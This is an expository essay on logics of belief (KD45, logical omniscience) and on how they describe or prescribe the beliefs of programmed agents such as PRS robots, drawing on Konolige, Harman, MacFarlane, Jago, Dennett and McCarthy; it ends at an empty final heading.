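# Describing and prescribing belief in artificial agents, and the use of a descriptive logic of belief

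## Logics of belief and programmed agents

A logic of belief, or doxastic logic, is a formal system for reasoning about what an agent believes. Philosophers developed the modern versions in the 1950s and 1960s with human believers in mind. By the 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence were applying them to robots, fault-diagnosis systems and other programs that store information about their surroundings and act on it. The same formulas can give a descriptive account of what such a program believes or a normative account of what it ought to believe. When the program's beliefs don't match the account, the error is in the account if it is descriptive and in the program if it is normative.

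### The belief operator

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) names Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) as the foundational text of the field. The language that grew out of it adds an operator, B, to ordinary propositional logic. For any sentence φ, Bφ is also a sentence, which reads "the agent believes that φ". If there are several agents, each has its own operator. Because φ can itself contain B, the language can also express beliefs about beliefs. For example, BBφ reads "the agent believes that it believes that φ".

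Hintikka explained the truth of such sentences by way of possible worlds, that is, complete ways things might be. An agent's beliefs rule out some of these worlds and leave others open, and the agent believes φ if φ holds in every world that its beliefs leave open. In the form now standard, a model consists of a set of worlds, a record of which simple sentences are true at each, and an accessibility relation R between worlds. To write wRw′ is to say that w′ is a world compatible with everything the agent believes at w. The truth definition for B is then:

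Bφ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every w′ such that wRw′.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea for knowledge with a woman called Zoe, who cannot see her yard but has sharp hearing. The hen in the yard always clucks, and the dog never barks. The sentences "there is a hen in the yard" and "there is a dog in the yard" can each be true or false, which gives four possible worlds. The clucking rules out the two without a hen. Both remaining worlds have a hen, so Zoe knows that there is a hen, but only one has a dog, so she does not know whether there is a dog.

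This picture changes in one way for belief, because an agent's beliefs can rule out the actual world. Suppose the hen has gone and the clucking comes from a recording. Zoe's beliefs still leave open only the two worlds with a hen, and the actual world is no longer among them. So she believes, falsely, that there is a hen. The truth definition allows this because it does not require every world to be accessible from itself.

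### The KD45 principles

Different restrictions on R yield different logics. *Logics for reasoning about knowledge and belief* (Reichgelt, 1989), a review for artificial intelligence researchers, reported a consensus that the best logic for belief was KD45, named after its four principles.

| Principle | In symbols | In words | Condition on R |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ) | An agent that believes an implication and its "if" part also believes the "then" part | None |
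| D | Bφ → ¬B¬φ | An agent never believes both a sentence and its negation | Serial: at least one world is accessible from every world |
| 4 | Bφ → BBφ | If an agent believes something, it believes that it does | Transitive: if wRw′ and w′Rw″, then wRw″ |
| 5 | ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ | If an agent does not believe something, it believes that it does not | Euclidean: if wRw′ and wRw″, then w′Rw″ |

A rule of inference goes with them: if φ is provable in the logic, so is Bφ.

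The match between principles and conditions follows from the truth definition. Principle 4 holds when R is transitive. If Bφ is true at w and w′ is accessible from w, then every world accessible from w′ is also accessible from w, so φ is true there and Bφ is true at w′. This holds for every such w′, so BBφ is true at w. Principle D holds when R is serial, because seriality ensures that some world is accessible from w. If none were, φ and ¬φ would both hold trivially in every accessible world, and the agent would believe everything.

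KD45 leaves out T, the principle that whatever the agent believes is true (Bφ → φ). T is acceptable for knowledge, since nobody can know a falsehood, and adding it to KD45 gives S5, a common logic of knowledge.

Reichgelt's consensus was a working one among people building systems, and philosophers have disputed parts of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls principle 5 "quite controversial", because it assumes the agent has a complete overview of its own state of mind, and it records objections to 4 as well. Programs may satisfy 5 more easily than people, since a program can search its whole store of beliefs, fail to find φ, and record the failure, if someone wrote it to do so. Caie, in *Doxastic Logic*, doubts that there is a fact about which system is right for an idealised believer. He thinks each system codifies a different idealisation, and one may be more useful than another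 for a given purpose.

### Logical omniscience

KD45 also describes an agent that believes every logical truth and every logical consequence of what it believes. This property is logical omniscience, and it follows from the truth definition in three lines:

1. Bφ is true at w exactly when φ is true at every world accessible from w.
2. A logical truth is true at every world, so it is true at every accessible one, and the agent believes it.
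3. If the agent believes some premises, they are all true at every accessible world; whatever follows from them is true at those worlds too, and the agent believes that as well.

The derivation does not use D, 4 or 5 and puts no condition on R, so choosing a different accessibility relation does not remove omniscience. On this account, an agent that believes the rules of chess also believes whatever they imply about whether White can force a win. The logic also has no model of an agent with conflicting beliefs if D is in force. If D is dropped, an agent with one pair of contradictory beliefs believes every sentence, because a contradiction implies everything.

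For people who study programs, the most damaging consequence concerns time. In *Computationally grounded account of belief and awareness for AI agents*, Alechina and Logan point out that if an agent already believes everything that follows from its beliefs, its deliberation takes no time. A real program uses processor cycles and memory to plan and solve problems, and its designer may want to know whether it will reach an answer before the answer is needed. Logicians have proposed several remedies, most of which give up or restrict the truth definition.

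Whether omniscience counts as a defect also depends on what the logic is for. Caie distinguishes three readings of doxastic logic. It may describe the beliefs of actual agents, describe those of idealised agents, or specify the features an agent's beliefs must have if the agent is to be rational. An idealisation can openly assume omniscience, as a physics problem can ignore friction. Omniscience is much harder to accept in a description of actual agents, although some philosophers, including Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, have argued that the nature of belief makes possible-worlds models fit actual believers. Both allow that people in some sense hold contradictory beliefs or miss consequences of what they believe.

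Caie's rational reading is the normative one, but writers on artificial agents also use "normative" for systems of obligation and permission. Obligations have their own logic, called deontic logic. Singh, Rao and Georgeff, in *Formal Methods in DAI* (distributed artificial intelligence), give its main axiom as Obl p → ¬Obl ¬p, which means that an agent has an obligation to bring about p only if it has none to bring about the opposite. The axiom has the same shape as D, but it concerns conduct. For example, a delivery robot may have an obligation to stay off the grass. A normative account of belief does not address that obligation, but it might include the rule that the robot should not believe the path is clear while also believing that a bicycle is lying across it.

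### Programmed agents

Computer science has many definitions of "agent", most of which mention some mixture of acting without direct human control, sensing and affecting an environment, responding promptly to changes, and pursuing goals. Logan (2013), in the lecture course *Multi-Agent Programming*, observes that many complex systems have these features to some degree, which makes it hard to decide which are really agents. He defines an agent as a computational system whose behaviour one can usefully describe in terms of beliefs, goals and similar attitudes, and whose programming language explicitly uses them.

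Most work of this kind follows the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman. A desire is a state the agent wants to bring about, and an intention is one it has committed to bringing about. In 1987 Bratman stressed that committing to plans reduces the time an agent needs to spend deliberating. For example, someone who has planned to attend a conference in April schedules other meetings around it and does not reconsider going each time an invitation arrives.

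The Procedural Reasoning System, or PRS, was arguably the first program built on this model. Its applications included fault diagnosis on the space shuttle and air traffic control, and many later BDI languages, including AgentSpeak, descend from it. A PRS agent holds its beliefs as a set of sentences, generally called a belief base, about what is currently true of its environment or itself. Some entries, such as physical laws, are permanent, while others change with the agent's sensor readings. The agent also has goals, a library of ready-made plans, and intentions, which are the plans it has chosen to carry out.

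Each plan has a trigger, a context and a body. In one of Logan's examples the trigger is the goal of having a working computer, and the context is that there is no smell of burning. The body tests whether the power is on and plugs the machine in if it is not. It ends with a reboot or, if there is still no power, a call to a technician. The PRS interpreter runs such plans in a repeating cycle:

1. New beliefs, from the sensors or from a plan, and new goals, from a user or from a plan, trigger some of the plans in the library.
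2. The interpreter compares the contexts of the triggered plans with the agent's current beliefs and goals, to find those that apply.
3. It adds one or more of the applicable plans to the intentions.
4. It picks one active intention, executes the next step, and starts again.

PRS has no built-in inference, though a programmer can write plans that perform some. Its designers made sure that every basic step finishes in finite time so that the system could work in real time. If its belief base contains "the power is off" and "if the power is off, the screen is dark", it does not contain "the screen is dark" until some plan adds it. A KD45 agent with the same two beliefs would believe at once that the screen is dark.

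### A robot with no word for "obstacle"

Many agents have no belief base. A wheeled robot, for example, might have a distance sensor on its left side and a program made of rules such as "if the value in memory location 7 is below 30, run the left motor faster than the right", which makes the robot turn right. No variable in the program is named "obstacle". Someone watching the robot may still find it natural to say that it believes there is an obstacle to its left, and that it turns right whenever it believes this. Alechina and Logan use a similar robot to argue that talking about beliefs can be useful even when the program does not represent any.

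Such talk describes the robot at the intentional level, in terms of beliefs, goals and intentions rather than variables and instructions. One advantage is that a description can apply to more than one program. The sentence "when it believes there is an obstacle to the left, it turns right" may be equally true of a second robot that uses a camera and shares no code with the first, and a designer can write it down before either program exists. However, the program does not determine whether a value of 29 in location 7 amounts to the belief that there is an obstacle, the belief that the sensor reads 29, or no belief at all, so anyone who describes a robot this way needs to state how they ascribe beliefs to it. One candidate method is Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which assigns to a system the beliefs it ought to have given its situation and its presumed desires. Another is a fixed translation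 from memory contents into beliefs.

The intentional level also makes some general facts easy to state. Alechina and Logan consider a designer who uses an ordinary program logic and encodes "the agent believes that p" as one simple sentence, u1, and "the agent has the goal that p" as another, u2. The notation then does not connect u1 with u2, or either of them with p. In a language with a belief operator B and a goal operator G, the designer can write Bp → ¬Gp for every p, meaning that the agent never has a goal that it believes is already achieved.

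### The agent's logic and the logic about the agent

Singh, Rao and Georgeff distinguish two uses of a formal language with a belief operator. An agent may use it internally to reason about the world or about other agents. A designer may use it externally to specify what an agent should do and to prove that the agent does it. The external use does not depend on the agent's ability to reason. The wheeled robot, for example, cannot reason, but its designer can prove theorems about what it believes and when.

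Singh, Rao and Georgeff think it infeasible, in general, for one language to serve both agents and their designers. An agent that must respond in real time needs a language it can compute with quickly, which limits what the language can express. A designer can accept slower reasoning but needs to describe every behaviour that a system of several agents can produce.

Alechina and Logan also separate the agent's logic from the logic used to reason about the agent, and this separation bears on the problem of omniscience. An agent that applies if-then rules to stored facts has a weak logic, which lets it substitute a particular thing into a general rule and infer q from p and "if p then q". The designer's logic may be full classical logic with operators for belief and time. "p or not-p" is a theorem of that logic, but whether the agent believes it depends on the agent's rules and how long they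 have been running. The possible-worlds definition merges the two logics, because it makes the agent believe every theorem of the designer's logic.

### Proving things about agents

The outside use is of practical interest mainly for verification, which establishes, by proof or exhaustive search, that every run of a system, as modelled, has a stated property. For the wheeled robot, the property might be that whenever it believes there is an obstacle to the left, it turns right within two steps. Testing covers only the runs that somebody thought to try, which is a serious limit for an autonomous system in an environment its designers do not control. Alechina and Logan also have larger aims, such as checking that a particular program will achieve its agent's goals across a given range of environments, or that an agent programming language conforms to general principles of rational agency.

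In theorem proving, one writes axioms that describe the program, including what each action does to the agent's beliefs, and then derives the property from them. In model checking, one represents the system as a set of states with transitions between them and writes the property as a formula, and an automatic procedure checks whether the formula is true in that structure. Once the structure is built, a model checker needs little human help, and if the property fails, the checker can usually produce a run that violates it. Model checking is difficult for large systems because each additional memory location multiplies the number of possible states. A proof can cover infinitely many states without visiting them one at a time, but finding a proof may take human guidance, and a failed attempt does not always show whether the property is false or the prover missed a proof.

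Both methods need a rule that determines whether Bp is true in each state of the program. The possible-worlds definition provides one only if there is a relation specifying which states are accessible from which, but the code of a BDI agent contains a belief base and a plan library and no such relation. One proposal, the interpreted system, links two states of the whole system whenever the agent's own part of the state is the same in both. Alechina and Logan prefer to read the agent's beliefs directly from its memory, without an accessibility relation.

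## What an agent believes and what it ought to believe

A rule for deciding whether Bp (the agent believes p) is true in a given state of a program can give the wrong answer, but what counts as wrong depends on whether the rule is meant to describe what the agent believes or prescribe what it ought to believe. When the rule doesn't match the agent, the rule needs correcting if it is descriptive, whereas the agent needs correcting if the rule is normative.

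The PRS agent described earlier has stored the premises for "the screen is dark" but not the conclusion. If its designer counts exactly the sentences in the belief base as its beliefs, the agent does not believe that the screen is dark, but principle K implies that it does. If the designer meant K as a description, K is false of this agent and the designer needs a weaker principle. If the designer meant K as a norm, the agent should have drawn the conclusion, and the designer needs to add a plan that draws it.

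The test works only if the designer can find out what the agent believes without relying on the account under test. Here the designer can do so by looking in the belief base. If someone ascribes beliefs to an agent by working out what it would be rational for it to believe, they cannot use those ascriptions to discover that the agent is irrational. A normative account can also be wrong, but an agent's failure to comply with it does not by itself show this, just as drivers' speeding does not show that the speed limit is wrong.

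Designers can also use a description as a specification. If a designer describes what a robot will believe and when, and then writes the program to match, any mismatch is an error in the program, as it would be if the description were a norm. But the beliefs in a specification need not be rational. A cautious designer may want a robot to believe that every obstacle is ten centimetres wider than its sensors indicate. Such a robot meets its specification but violates the norm that one should believe what one's evidence supports.

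### Two programs that decline to play chess

Kurt Konolige's *Belief and Incompleteness* describes a conversation between two computer agents, S1 and S2, that are about to play chess. S1 asks whether S2 knows the rules, and S2 says that it does. S1 replies that S2 must then know whether White has a forced win from the opening position. S2 thinks about this and agrees, so they conclude that there is no reason to play.

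Both agents incorporate the latest research, but neither they nor the fastest foreseeable computers could search all the possible games to find out whether White can force a win. *Belief and Incompleteness* argues that the agents' model of belief is incorrect because it assumes that an agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs.

The possible-worlds definition of belief leads to the same conclusion. Let r stand for the rules of chess and w for "White has a forced win". Chess is a finite game, so either w or ¬w follows from r. A logically omniscient agent that believes r therefore believes w or believes ¬w (Bw ∨ B¬w). S1 can work this out without knowing whether w is true, so it concludes that S2 must know the answer.

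S2 also ends up with a false belief about itself that KD45 cannot represent. S2 believes Bw ∨ B¬w, although it believes neither w nor ¬w. Principle 5 implies that an agent that believes neither also believes that it believes neither, and principle D implies that it cannot also believe that it believes one of them. A designer who used KD45 to diagnose S2's error would therefore have to conclude that the error was impossible.

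S1 needs a descriptive account of S2, because it wants to know what S2 knows in order to decide whether to play. Its account doesn't match what S2 knows, so the account needs correcting. Even if S2 ought to know whether White can force a win, on the grounds that it has all the information required, S1's inference is still a mistake, because "S2 ought to know" does not imply "S2 knows".

The assumption of omniscience would cause similar trouble in public-key encryption. Anyone may have the key that the sender uses, and this key and the encrypted message together determine the original message. An agent that assumed that eavesdroppers know every consequence of what they know would therefore see no point in encrypting anything. In practice, an eavesdropper would need an impossibly long computation to recover the message.

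In the 1980s Konolige described his subject as "robot psychology", an early statement of the descriptive aim for artificial agents. A theory of what people or robots believe is wrong if it implies that every agent that has learned the rules of chess knows whether White can force a win. Konolige gave each agent some basic beliefs and its own inference rules, which may be too weak to derive everything that follows from those beliefs. Someone who studies robots also has an advantage over someone who studies people, because they can inspect a robot's memory and program.

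### Three readings of epistemic logic

Philosophers made a similar complaint about epistemic logic, in the broad sense that includes logics of belief. In 1972 Max Hocutt imagined a "Logically Obtuse Man" who does not always draw the consequences of his beliefs and is therefore a counterexample to K. Hocutt thought this left logicians with a dilemma. They could say that their operator stands for something other than ordinary knowledge, in which case the system is not epistemic, or admit that some of its theorems are false, in which case it is not a logic.

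One reply to the problem of logical omniscience is to read the logic as a norm, so that omniscience is no defect. Yap (2014), in *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology*, traces this reply to E. J. Lemmon, who in 1959 took the logic to be about a fictional "rational man" who knows, at least implicitly, everything that follows from what he knows. The Obtuse Man falls short of this standard, but that does not refute the logic, just as a child's wrong sum does not refute arithmetic. Hocutt objected that the normative reading gets the explanation backwards, because the reason we should not believe contradictions is that they are already illogical. Hintikka did not accept the normative reading either. He held that logic determines only which conclusions we may draw from our premises, "if we wish and we are clever enough".

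The system is false as a description of real agents. Jago, in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, points out that if students believed everything that follows from their beliefs, nearly all of them would get full marks in a first-year logic exam, given a few further beliefs, such as that they should answer the questions and give the answers they think are true. Solaki (2021), in *Logical Models for Bounded Reasoners*, notes that people also fall short of the other idealisations in epistemic logic. They do not always know what they believe, and they make mistakes about what other people believe. Replacing full omniscience with a weaker principle does not help much. Even the principle that an agent that believes φ and believes ψ also believes "φ and ψ" can fail, because a program may store two sentences and never join them.

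Yap prefers to treat epistemic logic as an idealised scientific model, and she borrows the philosopher Michael Weisberg's classification of idealisations. In Galilean idealisation, scientists simplify a problem to make it easier to compute, and put the complications back when they have more computing power. In minimalist idealisation, they leave out whatever makes no difference to what they want to explain, as when they explain Boyle's law by assuming that gas molecules never collide. In multiple-models idealisation, they use several incompatible models for different purposes. For example, the United States National Weather Service uses three models of the world's weather.

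Yap finds some of each kind of idealisation in epistemic logic, but thinks multiple-models idealisation describes it most naturally, because logicians keep building new systems to capture different aspects of knowledge. For example, Johan van Benthem and Fenrong Liu studied agents with limited memories but unlimited powers of inference.

An idealisation can even strengthen an argument. In a Gettier case, someone has a justified true belief that is not knowledge. For example, a person may read the correct time from a clock without knowing that it stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Timothy Williamson modelled such cases with agents that are logically omniscient. Yap explains that this is not a drawback, because if even these agents lack knowledge in such cases, then ordinary people, who reason less well, should lack it too.

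Similar reasoning works for some claims about programs. Suppose that an omniscient agent in a robot's place would believe everything the robot believes in a certain state. If the omniscient agent would not believe that the path is clear, then the robot does not believe it either. But even if the omniscient agent would believe that there is an obstacle, the robot might not. The idealisation can therefore be used to show that a robot lacks a belief, but not that it has one.

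Colyvan (2013) also compares the idealisations of logic with those of science, such as the assumption that fluids are incompressible. But he treats logic, epistemology and decision theory as normative models, and argues that many so-called norms of rationality are merely idealisations that simplify the theorist's work. Yap sets the normative view aside rather than trying to refute it, and argues that epistemic logic can be useful without it.

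If epistemic logic is a descriptive model, a disagreement with a real agent counts against it only when the disagreement concerns something the model is supposed to get right. A model of an omniscient agent is of no use to S1, which needs to know what S2 can work out, just as a frictionless plane is of no use for calculating how far a car will skid. A weakness of this reading is that users of a model can excuse any failure as an idealisation unless they say in advance which parts should be accurate.

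### Does a logical consequence create an obligation?

The normative reading needs a rule that connects logic with belief. *The Normative Status of Logic*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls the simplest candidate the logical implication principle. Under this principle, if an agent's beliefs logically imply A, then the agent ought to believe A. Every agent then ought to believe everything that an omniscient agent would believe.

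The philosopher Gilbert Harman (1984) denied that logic supplies rules for what to believe, arguing that logical principles are not particularly about belief. Modus ponens, for instance, is the principle that q follows from p and "if p then q". It holds without exception, but it is not a rule for what a person who believes p and "if p then q" should do next. Such a rule would have to come from a theory of reasoning, which is about how to form, keep and give up beliefs.

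Suppose the PRS agent believes that the power is off and that if the power is off, the screen is dark. Its camera then shows a brightly lit screen. The logical implication principle requires the agent to believe that the screen is dark, but it would be more sensible for it to stop believing that the power is off. John Broome added that every sentence implies itself, so the principle also requires agents to believe whatever they already believe, however carelessly they formed the belief.

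Harman's best-known objection is that most consequences of a belief are not worth believing. If I believe that I am wearing blue socks, it follows that I am wearing blue socks or pigs can fly, and I could go on adding alternatives forever. Harman (2011), in *Notes on Practical Reasoning*, observes that inference takes time and uses limited resources, so it is not rational to use them to draw out the infinitely many implications of what one believes. He had earlier stated this as a principle, which Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota (2022), in *In Defense of Clutter*, quote as "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities". A robot that stored every sentence that followed from "there is an obstacle to the left" would run out of memory without learning anything useful about the obstacle.

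Other consequences are worth believing, but an agent cannot derive them. The shortest proof of an interesting theorem of arithmetic might have more steps than there are protons in the visible universe. The related principle that one ought to avoid inconsistent beliefs can be just as hard to follow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* cites Christopher Cherniak's calculation that a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency. There are 2¹⁴⁰, or about 1.4 × 10⁴², ways to assign "true" or "false" to 140 sentences. The encyclopedia describes this as the number of pairs of beliefs to check, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs. Modern programs can often settle consistency problems of this size without trying every assignment, but no known method is fast in every case.

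John MacFarlane responded to Harman by asking what better principles there might be. He calls a principle that links facts about logical consequence to norms for belief a bridge principle. In general form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a bridge principle says that if A₁, …, Aₙ entail C, then some norm applies to the agent's attitudes to A₁, …, Aₙ and C. MacFarlane varies this in three respects:

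- The norm may be an obligation, a permission or merely a reason, which other reasons can outweigh.
- It may concern believing C or not disbelieving C. To disbelieve C is to reject it, so someone who has never thought about C neither believes nor disbelieves it.
- The word "ought" (or "may", or "has reason to") may apply to different parts of the principle, as the table shows for the case in which A entails C.

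| Scope of "ought" | Principle | What it requires of an agent that believes A for no good reason |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | If the agent believes A, it ought to believe C | It must believe C |
| Wide | The agent ought to make it the case that if it believes A, it believes C | It must believe C or give up A |
| Both parts | If the agent ought to believe A, it ought to believe C | Nothing, if it is not true that it ought to believe A |

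Three kinds of norm, two attitudes to C and three scopes make eighteen principles. The logical implication principle combines an obligation, belief in C and narrow scope. Changing it to wide scope deals with the lit screen, because the agent can comply by giving up its belief that the power is off. It also deals with Broome's objection, because an agent always satisfies "if it believes A, it believes A". If the principle only forbids disbelieving C, the agent need not clutter its memory, since it can avoid disbelieving a sentence without storing it. If the principle applies only to entailments the agent knows about, it no longer requires proofs that are too long to find.

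With all three changes, the principle is that if an agent knows that some of its beliefs entail C, it ought not both to hold those beliefs and to disbelieve C. This demands far less than omniscience, and S2 complies with it without having any view on whether White can force a win. The principle may even be too weak in some cases. A robot may know that its beliefs entail that the path is blocked, suspend judgement about whether it is blocked, and drive on. The robot has not violated the principle, but has ignored a conclusion that matters for what it is doing.

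The preface paradox is a problem even for this weakened principle. An author has carefully researched every claim in her book and believes each one. She also believes that at least one of them is false, because she knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes. She knows that her individual beliefs entail that everything in the book is true, yet she disbelieves it. The principle forbids this, although her attitude seems reasonable. MacFarlane holds that she has two genuine obligations and cannot satisfy both. One can avoid the conflict by saying that logic gives her only a reason to be consistent, which other reasons can outweigh.

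Hartry Field instead puts the norm in terms of degrees of belief, from 0 for certainty that something is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. If A₁, …, Aₙ entail C, then an agent's degrees of belief (cr) ought to satisfy:

cr(C) ≥ cr(A₁) + … + cr(Aₙ) − (n − 1)

If the author makes ten claims and believes each to degree 0.99, her degree of belief that all ten are true must be at least 9.9 − 9 = 0.9. With a hundred claims, the minimum is 99 − 99 = 0, so she may be confident that the book contains a mistake. Small doubts about many premises can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. KD45 cannot represent this, because its B operator has no degrees and an agent that believes each claim also believes their conjunction.

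Niko Kolodny doubts that there are any norms of consistency as such. If a robot believes both that the path is clear and that it is blocked, its evidence fails to support at least one of these beliefs. On Kolodny's view, the only problem is the unsupported belief, which would be just as much of a problem without the conflicting one. Others are more hopeful about formal approaches. *Logic, Reasoning and Revision* (2015) responds to Harman with a model, based on epistemic and doxastic logic, meant to capture how logic bears on norms for belief. Whoever is right, the normative reading of KD45 needs more than the fact that one sentence follows from another.

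### Judgement and commitment

A theory of what agents ought to believe can still help to describe what they do believe. Jago holds that we should not ascribe a belief to an agent whose cognitive limitations would prevent it from assenting to that belief. Perfect rationality is therefore a poor guide to what an agent believes, but it does show what the agent commits itself to when it judges the world to be a certain way. If someone's judgements imply ψ and she rejects ψ, we can point out her mistake, and we would then expect her either to accept ψ or to withdraw one of the judgements.

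Jago proposes that judgements are a lower bound on an agent's beliefs and commitments are an upper bound. An agent believes everything it judges to be true, and it believes nothing that it is not committed to. If J is the set of its judgements, B the set of its beliefs and C(J) the set of its commitments, this means:

J ⊆ B ⊆ C(J)

The consequence relation that determines C(J) cannot be classical. In classical logic, "if p then q, or if q then r" is true whatever p, q and r are, because "if p then q" is true when q is true, and "if q then r" is true when q is false. A judgement about what to have for tea would therefore commit someone to countless sentences of this form on unrelated subjects. Someone who made two contradictory judgements would also be committed to everything. Jago therefore wants a relation that is relevant, so that premises must bear on the conclusion, and paraconsistent,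 so that a contradiction does not imply everything.

To apply this to a program, one has to decide what counts as a judgement. Jago describes judging as a conscious mental act, which most people would not ascribe to PRS. One could stipulate that a program judges a sentence to be true when it stores the sentence in its belief base. The PRS agent's judgements then include "the power is off" and "if the power is off, the screen is dark", and its commitments also include "the screen is dark". Its beliefs lie somewhere between the two sets. These bounds don't settle whether it believes that the screen is dark, so one needs further facts about the agent to decide.

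The upper bound is also open to question. Jago says we have many beliefs that we are too busy ever to consider, such as the belief that a chair will stay where it is while we sit down. We do not judge this to be true, and it is not obvious that it follows from anything we do judge to be true. If it does not, the belief is outside C(J). Letting such beliefs create their own commitments could save the bound, but then we would have to know some of the agent's beliefs before we could work out the bound.

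### Norms for agents with limits

Some philosophers think that limits of time and memory do not affect what agents ought to believe. They hold that a theory of rationality should first describe an ideal agent, which real agents should then try to approximate as closely as they can. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an adult who seems more rational than a young child because she checks more of her beliefs for consistency. But coming closer to the ideal is not always an improvement. A robot that spends its last second before a collision deriving irrelevant consequences is closer to omniscience than one that stops deriving and brakes. It is also unclear whether an ideal agent would reason at all, since it would already have every conclusion.

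Solaki argues that the principles people ought to follow when they reason should at least be informed by how they actually reason. She is replying to defenders of standard epistemic logic, who often say that it concerns how people ought to reason, so evidence about their mistakes is irrelevant. She looks for standards that agents with limited resources can meet. In her logical systems, each step of deduction uses some of the agent's cognitive resources, and the agent can draw a conclusion only if it has enough for all the steps. An agent can therefore be logically competent without believing everything that follows from its beliefs.

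If the norm were adjusted to fit whatever an agent does, no agent could ever be at fault, and the normative account would no longer differ from the descriptive one. To prevent this, we have to distinguish what an agent cannot do from what it merely fails to do. The distinction is familiar for people but harder to draw for programs, because an ordinary program, given its code and input, could not have done anything other than what it did. If that counted as a limit, a program whose programmer forgot to include modus ponens would have no obligation to use it.

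A designer can avoid this result by treating the hardware and the deadline as fixed and asking what a better program could have done with them. By that standard, S2 is at fault for agreeing that it knows whether White can force a win, since a search of its own memory would have shown that it had no answer. Lacking the answer is not a fault, because no program could have worked it out on any foreseeable machine.

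## Ascribing beliefs by assuming the agent is rational

Some philosophers try to find out what an agent believes by asking what it ought to believe. They have the descriptive aim of explaining and predicting what the agent does, but their method relies on a normative account of belief. The method does not require examining the agent's internal workings, so people can apply it to animals, strangers and machines whose programs they have never seen. But agents often fail to believe what they ought to, and someone who cannot look inside an agent needs some other way to allow for this.

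### Dennett's procedure

The background to this approach is W. V. O. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). Quine held that a strict description of the world would mention only the physical make-up and behaviour of organisms, not beliefs or desires, although in practice we cannot do without talk of beliefs. Jago quotes his view that there is often "just no saying" whether an ascription is true, even for someone who knows all the circumstances. If physical facts do not settle what an agent believes, ascribers need a principle for choosing. Daniel Dennett distinguishes a projective principle, on which we ascribe the beliefs we would have in the agent's circumstances, from a normative principle, on which we ascribe the beliefs the agent ought to have in them.

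Donald Davidson's principle of charity is normative. Davidson imagined someone interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter can tell which sentences the speaker accepts, but not what they mean or what the speaker believes, and working out either seems to require knowing the other. Under the principle of charity, the interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent. If the speaker accepts a sentence only when it is raining, the interpreter takes it to mean "it is raining". The same observations would also fit if the sentence meant "it is snowing" and the speaker were wrong every time.

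Dennett's intentional stance extends this kind of reasoning to anything whose behaviour we want to predict. The procedure has four steps, illustrated here with a robot vacuum cleaner:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose. The vacuum cleaner left its charging dock in the hall an hour ago, so it ought to believe that its battery is low and that the dock is in the hall.
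3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same grounds. It ought to want to recharge.
4. Predict that it will pursue its goals in the light of its beliefs. It will go to the hall.

For step 2, Dennett's rule is to ascribe every truth that is relevant to the system's interests and available from its experience. Because the rule covers only truths, it is not obvious how it allows for false beliefs. Some are easy to explain. If someone moves the dock to the kitchen while the vacuum cleaner is upstairs, it should still believe the dock is in the hall, since nothing in its experience suggests otherwise. Stephen Stich argued that other errors do not fit the procedure. Jago sets that dispute aside and focuses on what the procedure implies about an agent's reasoning.

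### McCarthy's case for machines

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defended a related position from an engineer's point of view in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He says that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand the machine, predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it. Ascription is most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, but most useful for those whose structure we hardly know.

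McCarthy's best-known example is a thermostat that can believe the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. Its goal is for the room to be OK. It has no other beliefs, including beliefs about its own beliefs. McCarthy admits that nobody needs these ascriptions to understand a thermostat, and that he chose the example partly as a provocation. Even so, the same ascriptions apply to thermostats that measure temperature in quite different ways.

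The benefit is larger for a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users. If it will not run somebody's program, perhaps it believes that he does not want to run, has just run, or has used up his quota. A technician can often test these hypotheses while knowing surprisingly little about the code. McCarthy thinks that ascribing beliefs helps even someone who has the complete program. The program's current state may be hard to observe, a simulation may be a billion times too slow, and a description in terms of beliefs may support general statements that no finite number of simulations could establish.

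Unlike Dennett, McCarthy does not work out beliefs by imagining an ideal agent. An ascriber proposes a predicate B(s, p), which specifies, for every state s of the machine and every sentence p, whether the machine believes p in s. The ascriber then judges the whole predicate by several criteria, including these:

- The beliefs include the sufficiently "obvious" consequences of some of them, and they are as consistent as possible.
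- New beliefs come from observation, from communication, or by logical or plausible inference from old beliefs.
- The machine does, to some extent, what it believes will achieve its goals.
- The predicate ascribes no more beliefs than it needs to account for the machine's behaviour and changes of state.

The last criterion ensures that stones have no beliefs. The others contain mild norms of rationality that fall well short of omniscience. McCarthy does not define "obvious", and the word is still hard to define. Mendonça (2022), in *Game Semantics, Quantifiers and Logical Omniscience*, reports that there is no consensus on how to restrict omniscience and says the challenge is to find adequate criteria for separating obvious consequences from the rest.

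### The student who should get full marks

Dennett's procedure begins with a much stronger assumption, namely that people are logically omniscient and have consistent beliefs. Jago objects that it therefore ascribes too many beliefs. With the premises set out separately, his example of the logic student becomes the following argument:

1. The procedure ascribes to a student the beliefs that a perfectly rational agent would have in her place.
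2. A perfectly rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs.
3. The correct answers in the exam follow from the definitions and rules that the student has learned.
4. The procedure therefore ascribes to her a belief in every correct answer, and predicts that she will get full marks if she answers as she believes.
5. Few students get full marks.

Dennett judges ascriptions by how well they predict, so the failed prediction counts against the procedure by his own standard.

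One could try to block step 4 with Dennett's distinction between belief and opinion. An opinion is a sentence that someone assents to, and it is all or nothing. Belief comes in degrees, follows the Bayesian rules of probability, and explains why we form the opinions we do. Perhaps the student believes the right answers but has not formed the corresponding opinions. Jago replies that the student can assent to a sentence on the basis of her beliefs only if she can see that they support it, and that otherwise she is guessing. The Bayesian rules do not lower the standard either, because in their usual form they give every logical truth a probability of 1.

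### Revising downwards

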